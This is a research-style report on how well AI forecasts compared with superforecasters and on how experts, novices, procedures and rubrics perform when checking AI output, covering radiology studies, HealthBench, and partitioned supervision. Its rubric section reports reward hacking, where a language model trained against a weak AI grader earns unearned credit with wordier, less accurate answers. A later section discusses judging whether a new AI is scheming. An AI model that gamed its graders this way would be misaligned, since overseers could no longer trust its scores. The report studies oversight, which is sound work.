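AI forecasters have improved so quickly that they may no longer need the help. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems' forecasts of future events against those of superforecasters. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that superforecasters still outperformed every model. By July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters.

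The best system came from Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. These results are consistent with equal accuracy, but also with a modest difference in either direction.

Cassi's system succeeds partly because of its procedure. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, discards what is old or irrelevant, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability. According to Alexander, general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. If so, a good procedure improves an AI forecaster about as much as six months of progress in the underlying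 models.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to how ForecastBench measured human forecasters. ForecastBench last collected superforecasters' predictions in July 2024 and must estimate statistically how they would have done on newer questions. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly revised their forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the outcome, but the objection is serious. Teamwork was the more effective part of the procedure in the 2011–13 tournament, and frequent revision was one of the main differences between superforecasters and everyone else. ForecastBench therefore measured talented people without much of the procedure that had helped them.

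The comparison also favours the humans because ForecastBench uses the median of many superforecasters' predictions. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that a crowd's median is usually more accurate than any one member's prediction. It would be fairer to compare one model with one person, or a crowd of models with a crowd of people. Cassi's system combines several models, so comparing it with the superforecasters' median is fairer than comparing a single model with that median.

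Some of the questions may also be too easy to answer by copying an existing forecast. About half of ForecastBench's question types come from prediction platforms, which already have a current price or community forecast. Good Judgment notes that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an earlier model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 forecasters with the prices they received. None clearly beat the price after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. When both start from a good price, they can get similar scores even if one is better at forecasting without it.

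The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by the start of December. More recent human forecasts come from a different tournament, in which the forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares ten of its professional forecasters with AI bots on the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the following scores for a team of the ten best bots against the professionals. A negative score means the professionals did better.

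| Round | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from chance. This result is stronger evidence of near-parity than ForecastBench because the human forecasts here are current. But four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. Choosing good forecasters also matters when the forecasters are AIs. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the professionals, so including the weaker bots would have erased most of the AI side's progress since 2025.

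Bots have done well in open competition too. De Neufville (2026), who works with a company that makes AI forecasters, notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot led the summer Metaculus Cup on 20 August and that bots held five of the top ten places. People may keep an advantage on less familiar kinds of question. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that AI was probably still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

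### Whether combining human and AI forecasts helps

Even if AI forecasters are as good as the best people, combining their forecasts could be more accurate than using either alone, depending on how correlated their errors are. Suppose neither is biased and a person's typical error is 1.25 times the AI's. The most accurate weighted average then gives the person's forecast positive weight only if the correlation between their errors is below 1 / 1.25, or 0.8. If the person's typical error is twice the AI's, the correlation has to be below 0.5.

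Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated on forecasting and social science questions. This correlation is a particular problem for someone who doesn't know how accurate the AI is. Byun and Wilder proved that such a person is guaranteed to gain from an AI's forecast if the forecast has at least a known minimum of useful signal and its errors tend not to go in the same direction as the person's own. When the errors go in the same direction, a guaranteed gain requires a better AI, a worse human forecaster or both.

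A procedure might reduce the overlap by asking the AI to focus on factors that other forecasters might have missed. When Byun and Wilder tried this, the correlation fell but did not consistently disappear.

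## How do experts and novices compare when they check AI?

Few studies of people checking AI compare novices who have a procedure with experts who don't, which is the deciding comparison in a four-group test. Most compare people with different levels of experience under the same conditions, or the same experts under different conditions.

### The nearest studies to a direct test

In Stall Catchers, an online game, volunteers watch clips of blood vessels in mouse brains and judge whether the blood in one vessel is flowing or has stalled. An algorithm then combines several volunteers' answers. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports that the combined answer is at least as accurate as a trained laboratory technician's. This compares several volunteers with one technician, and nobody is checking an AI, but the procedure does make up for the volunteers'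 lack of training.

*VerifiedLab* (2026) made the comparison with AI overseers. Models from four families checked chemistry data with or without a set of written rules, and the researchers measured how often the models agreed with a reference that experts helped set. In three families, the smallest model with the rules agreed with the reference more often than the largest model without them. In the fourth, the difference was too small to tell which did better.

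This result is weaker evidence for procedure than it looks, because in the same three families the largest model was less accurate than the smallest even when neither had the rules. Size was therefore a poor stand-in for expertise. The rules also helped by defining what counts as a match. Without them, a model might reject "500 mg" because the reference had "0.5 g". Much expert knowledge may be harder to write down than a convention like that.

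The best evidence on how a procedure affects human experts comes from *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited specialists with doctoral-level training to check claims in AI-written research reports. Each specialist had published in the field, proposed the reports' research questions and picked the three reports they felt most confident about. The researchers hid claims with known answers among the rest. Most of these hidden claims contained a planted error, such as a misattributed citation or an overstated conclusion. Specialists working unaided judged 87 of 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%).

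The specialists then followed a procedure called Audit-then-Score. An AI checked the same claims and had to submit evidence whenever it disagreed with the current verdict. The specialist changed the verdict only if the AI's case was stronger than the existing case. Three rounds, each with a stronger AI system, raised accuracy to 90.9%. The table breaks down the first round, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

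| Specialist at first | AI | Specialist after the audit | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |

The AI was right about 104 claims (73%), so a novice who accepted all its verdicts would have beaten the unaided specialists by 12 percentage points. With the procedure, the specialists were right about 115 (80%), more than they or the AI managed alone. Unaided, they had been right about 23 claims that the AI got wrong, and they switched to the wrong answer on only four of these. But the procedure corrected none of their errors on the 16 claims that the AI also got wrong.

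Some of the gain could have come from checking the claims a second time, since no group rechecked them without the AI's evidence. Also, 120 of the 143 hidden claims contained planted errors, so someone who marked every claim as unsupported would have scored 84%. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often specialists would reject true claims in ordinary use.

No novices took part, but Huang and colleagues had AI systems audit one another. A weaker system audited a stronger one about as well as the stronger one audited it, which suggests that the available evidence limited the audits more than the auditor's judgment did. If the same is true of people, novices could get much of the benefit. They may not get all of it, because specialists kept 19 correct answers despite the AI's verdict against them.

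*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes a similar sequence. Researchers first commented freely on AI answers to questions about their own papers, then worked through a list of questions about possible errors. This study also included only experts, and a second reading can turn up new errors even without a list.

### Wrong advice and medical experience

Medical researchers have more often compared people with different levels of experience under the same conditions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. Its suggestions were right for the first ten, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

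In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with diagnostic advice, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts wrote all the advice, though some participants believed it came from an AI.

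The table compares accuracy in the two studies. The X-ray figures are estimates based on how many physicians answered both, one or neither of the wrong-advice cases correctly, and on the reported difference in accuracy between right and wrong advice.

| Readers | Advice right | Advice wrong | All cases | Accepting all advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 70% |
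| Mammograms, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 70% |
| Mammograms, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 70% |
| Chest X-rays, other physicians | 75% | 38% | 66% | 75% |
| Chest X-rays, radiologists | 90% | 50% | 80% | 75% |

In each study, the most expert group was more accurate than someone who accepted all the advice would have been, and the less expert groups were less accurate. The experts' one-point lead on mammograms is too small to mean much.

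Experience helped mammogram readers much more when the AI's advice was wrong. The most experienced readers were 2.6 percentage points more accurate than the least experienced when the advice was right, and 25.7 points more accurate when it was wrong. Across all 40 mammograms, their lead was about 9.5 points. If the AI were right 95% of the time and readers remained as accurate with right and wrong advice as they were here, that lead would shrink to 3.8 points, although the most experienced readers would still overcome more than twice as many of the AI's errors. An organisation that looked only at overall accuracy could easily conclude that it no longer needed experienced readers.

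But experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong advice. The most experienced were still wrong on more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong advice. In the X-ray study, each radiologist saw two cases with wrong advice, and 28% got both right while another 28% got both wrong. Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when it was labeled as coming from an AI, but the label made no clear difference to their diagnoses.

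In one study, inexperienced mammogram readers gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill two out of ten, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions that the study's figures can't be applied directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. The results are better evidence of how people respond to bad advice than of how often current systems would mislead them.

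In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans, with and without an AI that sometimes raised false alarms. Without AI, the inexperienced, moderately experienced and most experienced readers rated the false-alarm scans as unremarkable in 19, 18 and 19 of 30 readings. When they saw the AI's false alarms, the figure fell to 7 for the inexperienced readers and 14 for the moderately experienced ones, but stayed at 19 for the most experienced. The most experienced readers' advantage was in resisting the AI, though in groups this small a few individuals could account for the difference.

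Novices can look like experts when the advice is always right. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave physicians only correct advice. When marks on the X-ray showed where the problem was, physicians who weren't radiologists did as well as radiologists. But anyone who accepted every suggestion would have had a perfect score. The result shows that a good display helps novices follow good advice, but the study couldn't test whether they would catch bad advice, which oversight requires.

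### Experts who gave the AI too little weight

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found the opposite mistake. They gave 227 professional radiologists chest X-rays with or without an AI's probabilities, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The standard of truth was the combined opinion of five senior specialists. By that standard the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their diagnoses on average. Seeing the patient's history did. (The AI was an image classifier published in 2019, so its accuracy is out of date.)

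The radiologists shifted towards the AI's predictions, but not far enough. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before anyone reads the X-ray. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and the AI gives the same figure. If they had separate evidence, the odds would multiply to 16 to 1, or about 94%. If both relied on the same shadow, the right answer might still be about 80%. Agarwal and colleagues show that underweighting an AI can't by itself make its help harmful, but double counting evidence can.

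Because of these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. Many more would go to a radiologist with AI help if radiologists correctly combined the AI's assessment with their own. Doing this takes skill in weighing evidence, which years of reading X-rays evidently don't guarantee.

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) uses data on 140 radiologists to examine what predicts who benefits from AI. Years of experience, specialising in chest images and previous use of AI tools didn't reliably predict it. Less accurate radiologists didn't consistently gain more either.

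Yu and colleagues also show how a study can wrongly find that AI helps weak performers most. Someone who has bad luck on a set of cases will look like a weak performer, then seem to improve when they judge those cases again with AI. The researchers found a strong link between skill and improvement when they measured both on the same cases, but no clear link across all the conditions combined when they used separate cases.

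### When experts should ignore the AI

A simple rule might help experts use AI better. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues asked 302 people, mostly dermatologists, trainees and general practitioners, to choose among seven diagnoses for images of skin. Seeing an AI's probability for each diagnosis raised their accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. The AI alone averaged 77.7% across the seven diagnoses on a standard test set.

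Less experienced people tended to gain more, but the correlation was weak, at −0.18. Confidence mattered more among experts. Those with over ten years' experience gained 13 points when unsure of their first diagnosis and nothing when confident. Tschandl and colleagues suggest that confident experts should ignore the AI. Similarly, in the study by Agarwal and colleagues, AI predictions improved radiologists' performance when they were uncertain and worsened it when they were confident.

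The rule is based on only 15 experts in the skin cancer study, and it depends on confidence being a good guide to accuracy. The specialists who checked research reports were also highly confident, but they were right 60.8% of the time. On one problem in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), participants were 80.0% confident in their checking but 47.8% accurate.

The rule also doesn't help an expert who is unsure about a case that the AI gets wrong. When Tschandl and colleagues altered the AI's probabilities to favour a wrong diagnosis, people at every level of experience were liable to do worse than they had without the AI's help.

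Image classifiers have improved since 2020, but the most experienced dermatologists are still useful. In a study of skin cancer diagnosis in realistic settings, which Anriot and colleagues published in JAMA Dermatology in June, none of the AI models tested outperformed dermatologists with more than a decade of experience (HCPLive, 2026).

### Four groups with the same AI

Inkpen and colleagues' main experiment comes closer to the four-group design. They recruited 58 Stall Catchers volunteers, who judged clips first alone and then with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. They sorted the volunteers by their accuracy without AI.

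| Volunteers | Number | Practice round | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low performers | 16 | 53% | 51% | 67% |
| Middle performers | 33 | 68% | 68% | 74% |
| High performers | 9 | 83% | 88% | 88% |

The problem Yu and colleagues describe could have affected this study, but the low performers had done almost as badly in the practice round, so bad luck can explain little of their 16-point gain. The high performers' 88% without AI may have included some good luck. If so, the AI may have helped them slightly.

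If the AI's suggestion counts as the procedure, it adds an average of 8 points (16 for low performers and 0 for high performers), while skill adds an average of 29 (37 without the suggestion and 21 with it). Low performers with the suggestion were still 21 points behind high performers without it. But a bare suggestion is a weak procedure, with no instructions for checking anything. The "experts" were also the people who did best at this same task, which exaggerates what an employer could gain by hiring on credentials.

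People's accuracy also depended on the kind of mistakes the AI made. Without help, they recognised 75% of flowing vessels but only 57% of stalled ones, so middle performers did best with an AI that rarely missed a stall but raised many false alarms. Their accuracy rose from 70% to 80%, and six of the eight beat the AI. In another group of middle performers, who used an equally accurate AI that missed many stalls, accuracy rose from 68% to 72%, and five of 13 beat the AI. The groups were small, but the results suggest an organisation could get more from its existing overseers by choosing an AI whose mistakes they can recognise.

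### How large the knowledge gap can be

In some subjects, effort does little to make up for a lack of knowledge. David Rein and colleagues designed GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions published in 2023, to be hard to answer by searching the web. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, skilled non-experts with web access got 34% right, compared with 65% for people with doctorates in the subject. Each question has four options, so guessing would get about 25% right. If people guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, the non-experts knew about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%.

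AI has since passed both groups, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scoring 96.3%. The human figures appear to cover the full set of questions and the AI's score only a harder subset of 198. The comparison therefore isn't exact, but the different question sets can't explain such a large gap.

If an expert corrected half of this AI's errors but wrongly replaced more than about 2% of its correct answers, overall accuracy would fall. However, GPQA tests answering questions rather than checking answers, and an expert may be able to find a flaw in an argument they couldn't have produced.

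### Expertise among people who use coding agents

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is the largest recent study of how expertise affects work with AI. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read the transcripts and rated each person's expertise in the task at hand on a five-point scale. An accountant who had never used Python could therefore count as an expert by telling Claude exactly which accounting rules a script had to enforce.

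A session counted as a verified success if the person seemed to achieve their goal and there was hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. In sessions with similar tasks, novices had a verified success 15% of the time, and people rated intermediate or higher did 28% to 33% of the time. When a session ran into trouble, novices still reached a verified success 4% of the time, and experts 15%.

Occupation made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a verified success rate of 34%, compared with 29% for everyone else. Anthropic concludes that understanding the problem matters more than being able to program. If so, a payroll specialist might be better at directing a coding agent to write payroll software than a programmer who has never run a payroll.

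The study doesn't separate domain expertise from oversight skill, though. Claude based its ratings partly on what people asked it to verify and on whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them, but a good overseer asks for checks and makes corrections in any subject. The ratings may also be partly circular, because a person whom Claude keeps correcting will look like a novice, and their session will probably fail anyway.

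A session can also pass its tests and still contain the kind of silent defect that Dissanayake and colleagues studied. In their experiment, advanced programmers fixed more of these defects than intermediate ones, whereas in Anthropic's data most of the benefit of expertise appeared by the intermediate level. Finding hidden errors may take more than the working knowledge needed to complete a task, but the experiment was small, so this is only a plausible guess.

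### Knowledge that experts have but don't use

The evidence supports two common views of experts as overseers, that they catch errors no procedure would reveal and that they trust themselves or the AI too much. Experienced radiologists overcame more than twice as many wrong suggestions as beginners, and the specialists in *DeepFact* kept 19 correct answers that the AI would have got wrong. But the same radiologists still misjudged most of the mammograms that came with wrong advice, and the specialists had missed many planted errors in their own fields.

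The two views are compatible if experts often know enough to catch an error but fail to use what they know. For example, in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists assessed breast images alongside AI estimates of cancer risk, some of which were wrong. Even when trainees put an image in the right diagnostic category, they changed their plan for the patient to follow the AI's mistaken estimate 19.4% of the time. They chose the wrong category but the right plan in only 4.3% of evaluations.

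If that is common, procedures could help experts as much as novices, because experts have more unused knowledge to draw on. The 30-point gain in *DeepFact* fits this explanation, though some of the knowledge came from the AI. On some tasks, procedures may therefore help experts more, unlike in the invented example at the start of this report, where the protocol helped novices more.

How much a novice could gain depends partly on the kind of knowledge the expert uses. In the 2021 X-ray study, wrong advice was especially damaging in two cases where the disease was behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, places where physicians are known to miss it. Recognising disease there takes training, but a reminder is enough to make someone look.

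## Can expert knowledge be built into the procedure?

Many procedures contain decisions that an expert has already made. A reminder to look behind the heart can be a step in a procedure, but it works only because someone already knew that physicians miss disease there. The written rules in *VerifiedLab* helped small models partly because they specified in advance when two chemistry values count as a match. The protocol for the payments dispute works because its designer knew that if a total is wrong, at least one of its parts must be wrong.

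A procedure without expert knowledge may do little, as with the research suggestions GPT-4 wrote for freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study. Procedure and expertise therefore partly overlap. If an expert writes their knowledge down as rules, a four-group test will measure its effect as part of the procedure's effect. But some useful procedures, such as averaging several reviewers' probabilities, need no knowledge of the subject.

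Writing knowledge down can make it much cheaper to use. In the invented example at the start of this report, an expert's check cost $40 and a novice's check with the protocol cost $10. If an expert charges $3,000 to write the protocol, the savings cover that fee after 100 checks, provided the novices who follow it are accurate enough.

### Criteria that experts write once

A grading rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, each with a weight. Suppose someone asks an AI about chest pain, and a physician decides that a good answer tells the person to call an ambulance (weight 5), asks how long the pain has lasted (3) and explains why it could be serious (2). An answer that does only the first and third scores 7 out of 10. The physician writes the criteria once, and other people or AI models can apply them to thousands of answers.

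The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, and GPT-4.1, an AI model, grades answers against those criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the data OpenAI collected to test this grader. In that data, 186 of the project's 262 physicians judged whether answers met 34 widely used criteria. Two to five physicians judged each of 29,511 cases, and they disagreed in 22.5% of them.

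Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a grader that always said "met" would agree with them 77% of the time. OpenAI instead used macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to accuracy on "met" and "not met". That grader would score about 0.44, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the same data a newer open model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.698, and physicians scored 0.672 against one another.

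The choice of grader can change the score, though. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had two AI models grade the same answers, one gave an overall score of 59.9% and the other 69.3%.

Choosing different physicians would have done little to reduce the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information, compared with 13.4% where only the medicine was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was. Supplying missing details might therefore help more, although these categories of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. All the judges were physicians, so the result doesn't show that a layperson would have done as well.

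*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing people with different levels of expertise. Two groups of Chinese physicians applied the same criteria to the same 2,750 AI answers. Most of the first group were still in training, and all of the second were more senior. The table shows macro F1 against each group.

| Who applied the criteria | Agreement with junior group | Agreement with senior group |
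|---|---|---|
| The other group of physicians | 0.772 | 0.772 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 |
| Small AI model | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Same model, trained on physicians' verdicts | 0.844 | 0.808 |

The small model agreed with each group about as well as the groups agreed with each other, and training on physicians' verdicts made it agree more. The answers used in training came from other AI models but apparently were about the same 250 medical cases, so the model may have learned how physicians read these particular criteria and might do less well with new ones.

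Rubrics also save less expert time than they seem to. Each of the 2,500 cases in *ClinConsensus* has 30 criteria, and about 42% of all the criteria apply to only one case. Graders can reuse a question's criteria for each new answer to it, but a new question often needs new criteria, so a hospital whose patients ask new questions every day would need someone to keep writing them.

### Answers that meet the criteria and get worse

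Developers also use rubrics in training, rewarding a model for answers that meet the criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a risk called rubric exploitation, in which the model learns to score well while violating the intent of the criteria.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) showed how this happens in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small language model on medical and science questions, and an AI grader decided which criteria each answer met. Three stronger models not used in the training checked the grader's decisions.

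With a weak grader, the model increasingly received credit it didn't deserve. For example, the grader accepted answers that covered only one of two required points or merely mentioned the right topic. Early in the medical training, all three checkers rejected 39% of the criteria that the grader had newly credited, and by the end they rejected 65%. With a better grader, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

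The better grader didn't solve the problem, because the criteria had gaps. The three checkers comparing medical answers preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. Training had made the answers more complete but also less accurate, less relevant and much wordier.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 8.6% to correctness or to things it should avoid. In the chest pain example, an answer could add five false statements and still score 7 out of 10. An expert who read the answer would notice the false statements, but a grader who only applied the criteria would not count them.

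An automated system generated the training rubrics, but the physicians' criteria in HealthBench also lean towards content (76.1% of the weight, against 22.5%), and the researchers found a similar pattern there. Listing the facts that an answer should include is easier than listing every way it could mislead. The evidence is limited because AI models made all the quality judgments and the researchers trained each version only once. They also didn't test whether adding criteria about errors would help.

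Longer answers can raise scores even when nobody trains on the rubric. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues gave one model extra medical training, which raised its HealthBench score by 10.0 points. Its answers also became more than 50% longer, and adjusting for length reduced the gain to 4.6 points.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step so that a model can't rely on a fixed template. This may make the existing criteria harder to exploit, but it can't add missing ones. Asking experts which answer they prefer overall would cover problems missing from the rubric, but such preferences are inconsistent. In data used by Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues, two clinicians comparing the same pair of answers had an agreement score of only 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An organisation might do better to use rubrics for routine checks and have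 several experts read a sample of the high-scoring answers in full.

### Specialists who can only rule out an answer

A rubric needs an expert who knows what a good answer looks like. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers questions that cross so many fields that no such expert exists. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to rule out a heart problem.

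In their protocol, each question has *K* possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. The organiser picks one of the answers at random and asks that specialist whether it is correct. A yes gives the right answer, while a no rules out one wrong answer. The organiser can then estimate the AI's accuracy, *A*, from how often it chose an answer that a specialist ruled out:

1. When the AI is right, its choice is never the one ruled out.
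2. When the AI is wrong, it has chosen one of the *K* − 1 wrong answers. The ruled-out answer is equally likely to be any of these, so the two match with probability 1 / (*K* − 1).
3. The AI therefore picks the ruled-out answer with frequency *q* = (1 − *A*) / (*K* − 1).
4. Rearranging gives *A* = 1 − (*K* − 1)*q*.

With four options and *q* = 0.1, the AI's accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70%. As a check, if the AI gets 30 of 100 questions wrong, the ruled-out answer will match its choice on about a third of those 30, or ten.

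The formula works even if the AI picks the most tempting wrong answer every time it makes a mistake, because the organiser chooses at random which option to ask about. If specialists chose which answers to rule out, they might pick ones so obviously wrong that the AI never chose them, and the formula would give the AI 100%.

The estimate is less precise than one based on right answers. Yin and colleagues' formula puts the number of ruled-out answers needed to match the precision of one right answer at 1 + (*K* − 2) / *A*, where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the AI's accuracy. That is about 3.9 with four options and 70% accuracy, but 71 with 16 options and 20% accuracy.

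Yin and colleagues tested the method on exam questions with known answers. The table compares the AI's accuracy on the full set with estimates from small samples, averaged over three runs. The standard deviation between runs is in brackets.

| Questions | Options | Full set | Estimate from right answers | Estimate from ruled-out answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 4 | 92.7% | 92.9% (1.4) | 92.7% (1.5) |
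| Graduate-level science | 4 | 59.5% | 64.2% (1.7) | 59.2% (3.8) |
| Competition mathematics | 5 | 44.2% | 47.6% (3.9) | 48.4% (10.8) |
| Mixed professional subjects | 10 | 78.0% | 78.3% (1.7) | 77.0% (12.5) |

The averages were close to the true figures, but with ten options a single run could easily be off by 12 points. Combining a few right answers with many ruled-out ones gave much steadier estimates. The researchers also used ruled-out answers to guide an automated search for better ways of prompting and combining AI models. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three sets of questions, but the researchers tried two scoring rules and reported whichever did better.

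No specialists took part in these experiments. The researchers generated the ruled-out answers from the answer keys, so the tests confirm the mathematics but don't show that real experts can rule out wrong answers correctly. Suppose there are four options, the AI is 70% accurate, and specialists wrongly reject the correct answer 20% of the time when the organiser asks about it. The formula would then estimate the AI's accuracy at about 59%. Mistakes on this scale are plausible, because the specialists who checked research reports in *DeepFact* missed many errors in their own fields.

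The method is also better at measuring an AI's overall accuracy than at catching its mistakes. With four options, asking one specialist exposes only half of the AI's errors, those where the organiser happens to ask about the AI's choice or the right answer. To catch them all, the organiser would need to ask the specialist responsible for the AI's chosen answer each time, and that specialist would always have to be right.

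When no single expert can judge the whole problem, partitioned supervision uses several narrow experts and a rule for combining their answers. The procedure adds a lot, but it can't work without the specialists. Someone also has to turn the problem into a list of options that includes the right answer. Yin and colleagues suggest that engineers could find the source of a software fault by each ruling out their own component, but many open-ended questions are harder to divide among specialists.

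### Judgments that remain after a task is split up

Splitting up a task helps most when the last step is simple, like looking up one payment. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that several parts of some tasks will still need difficult judgments.

Their main example is a plan to have AI agents research whether the next, more capable AI is safe. The final report must include an estimate of the probability that the new AI is scheming, meaning that it is pursuing a hidden goal. Part of that task is deciding how relevant a particular experiment is. The experiment may have used a different model that researchers deliberately gave a flaw, and experts can reasonably disagree about how much such a model reveals about the new AI. If the judge gives the experiment too much weight, any safety report that relies on it could be wrong. Splitting the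 task therefore still leaves a smaller question that requires expertise.

Bowkis and colleagues also give the natural reply, that splitting still helps as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. They consider it an open question whether this is true of safety research.

Even if each part of a task is easier to judge than the whole, splitting the task may not make the judge more accurate overall. Suppose a judge would be right about the whole question 70% of the time. If the task splits into five parts, the conclusion depends on all five, and the judge is right about each 90% of the time, then the judge gets all five right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), assuming independent errors. To do better than 70%, the judge would have to be right about each part more than about 93% of the time. A specialist for each part might reach that level when a generalist can't, so although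 splitting a task can reduce the need for experts, it can also make them more useful.

Combining the parts takes judgment too. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each provide evidence that the new AI isn't scheming. Suppose the judge starts with a 50% chance of scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the AI is safe as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless, the chance of scheming is about 5%.

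Every paper could be sound on its own terms, and a reviewer who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong. A rule that reviewers must list each paper's assumptions would help them notice the stated ones. Reviewers would still need to know the field to recognise an unstated assumption and judge how likely it is to be wrong.

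## Where do the gains from better procedures stop as models improve?

An expert reviewer can add only what the AI has missed, and models miss less as they improve. A procedure that used to help may stop helping for any of four reasons. People may no longer know anything the AI doesn't, or the AI may check better without them. The judge may be unable to verify the help the procedure provides. And if developers train an AI on a judge's verdicts, it may learn to exploit the judge.

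### People run out of things the AI doesn't know

Sending an AI's doubtful cases to people improves overall accuracy by *r*(*H* − *A*), where *r* is the share of cases people receive, and *H* and *A* are the people's and the AI's accuracy on those cases. As the AI improves, *r* and *H* − *A* both tend to shrink, since it has fewer doubtful cases and people have less of an advantage on those that remain. The figures below are invented and assume 1,000 cases and $5 for each human check.

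| | Older AI | Newer AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cases sent to people | 200 | 80 |
| Cases people get right | 150 | 56 |
| Cases the AI would have got right | 120 | 53 |
| Gain in overall accuracy | 3 points | 0.3 points |
| Cost of each extra right answer | $33 | $133 |

People are only slightly less accurate on the newer AI's doubtful cases (70% instead of 75%), but the gain from sending those cases to people is nine-tenths smaller. If a third AI would get 60 of the same 80 cases right, sending the cases to people, who would get 56 right, would lose four correct answers.

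Practice or a better display can postpone the point at which the gains stop. The raters in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study became more accurate with practice, and a 5-point improvement on the newer AI's doubtful cases would raise the gain from three extra right answers per 1,000 to seven, which is still small. The rule of answering the questions you know and otherwise deferring to the AI also loses its value as models improve. In freestyle chess, engines playing alone eventually caught up with teams of humans and engines.

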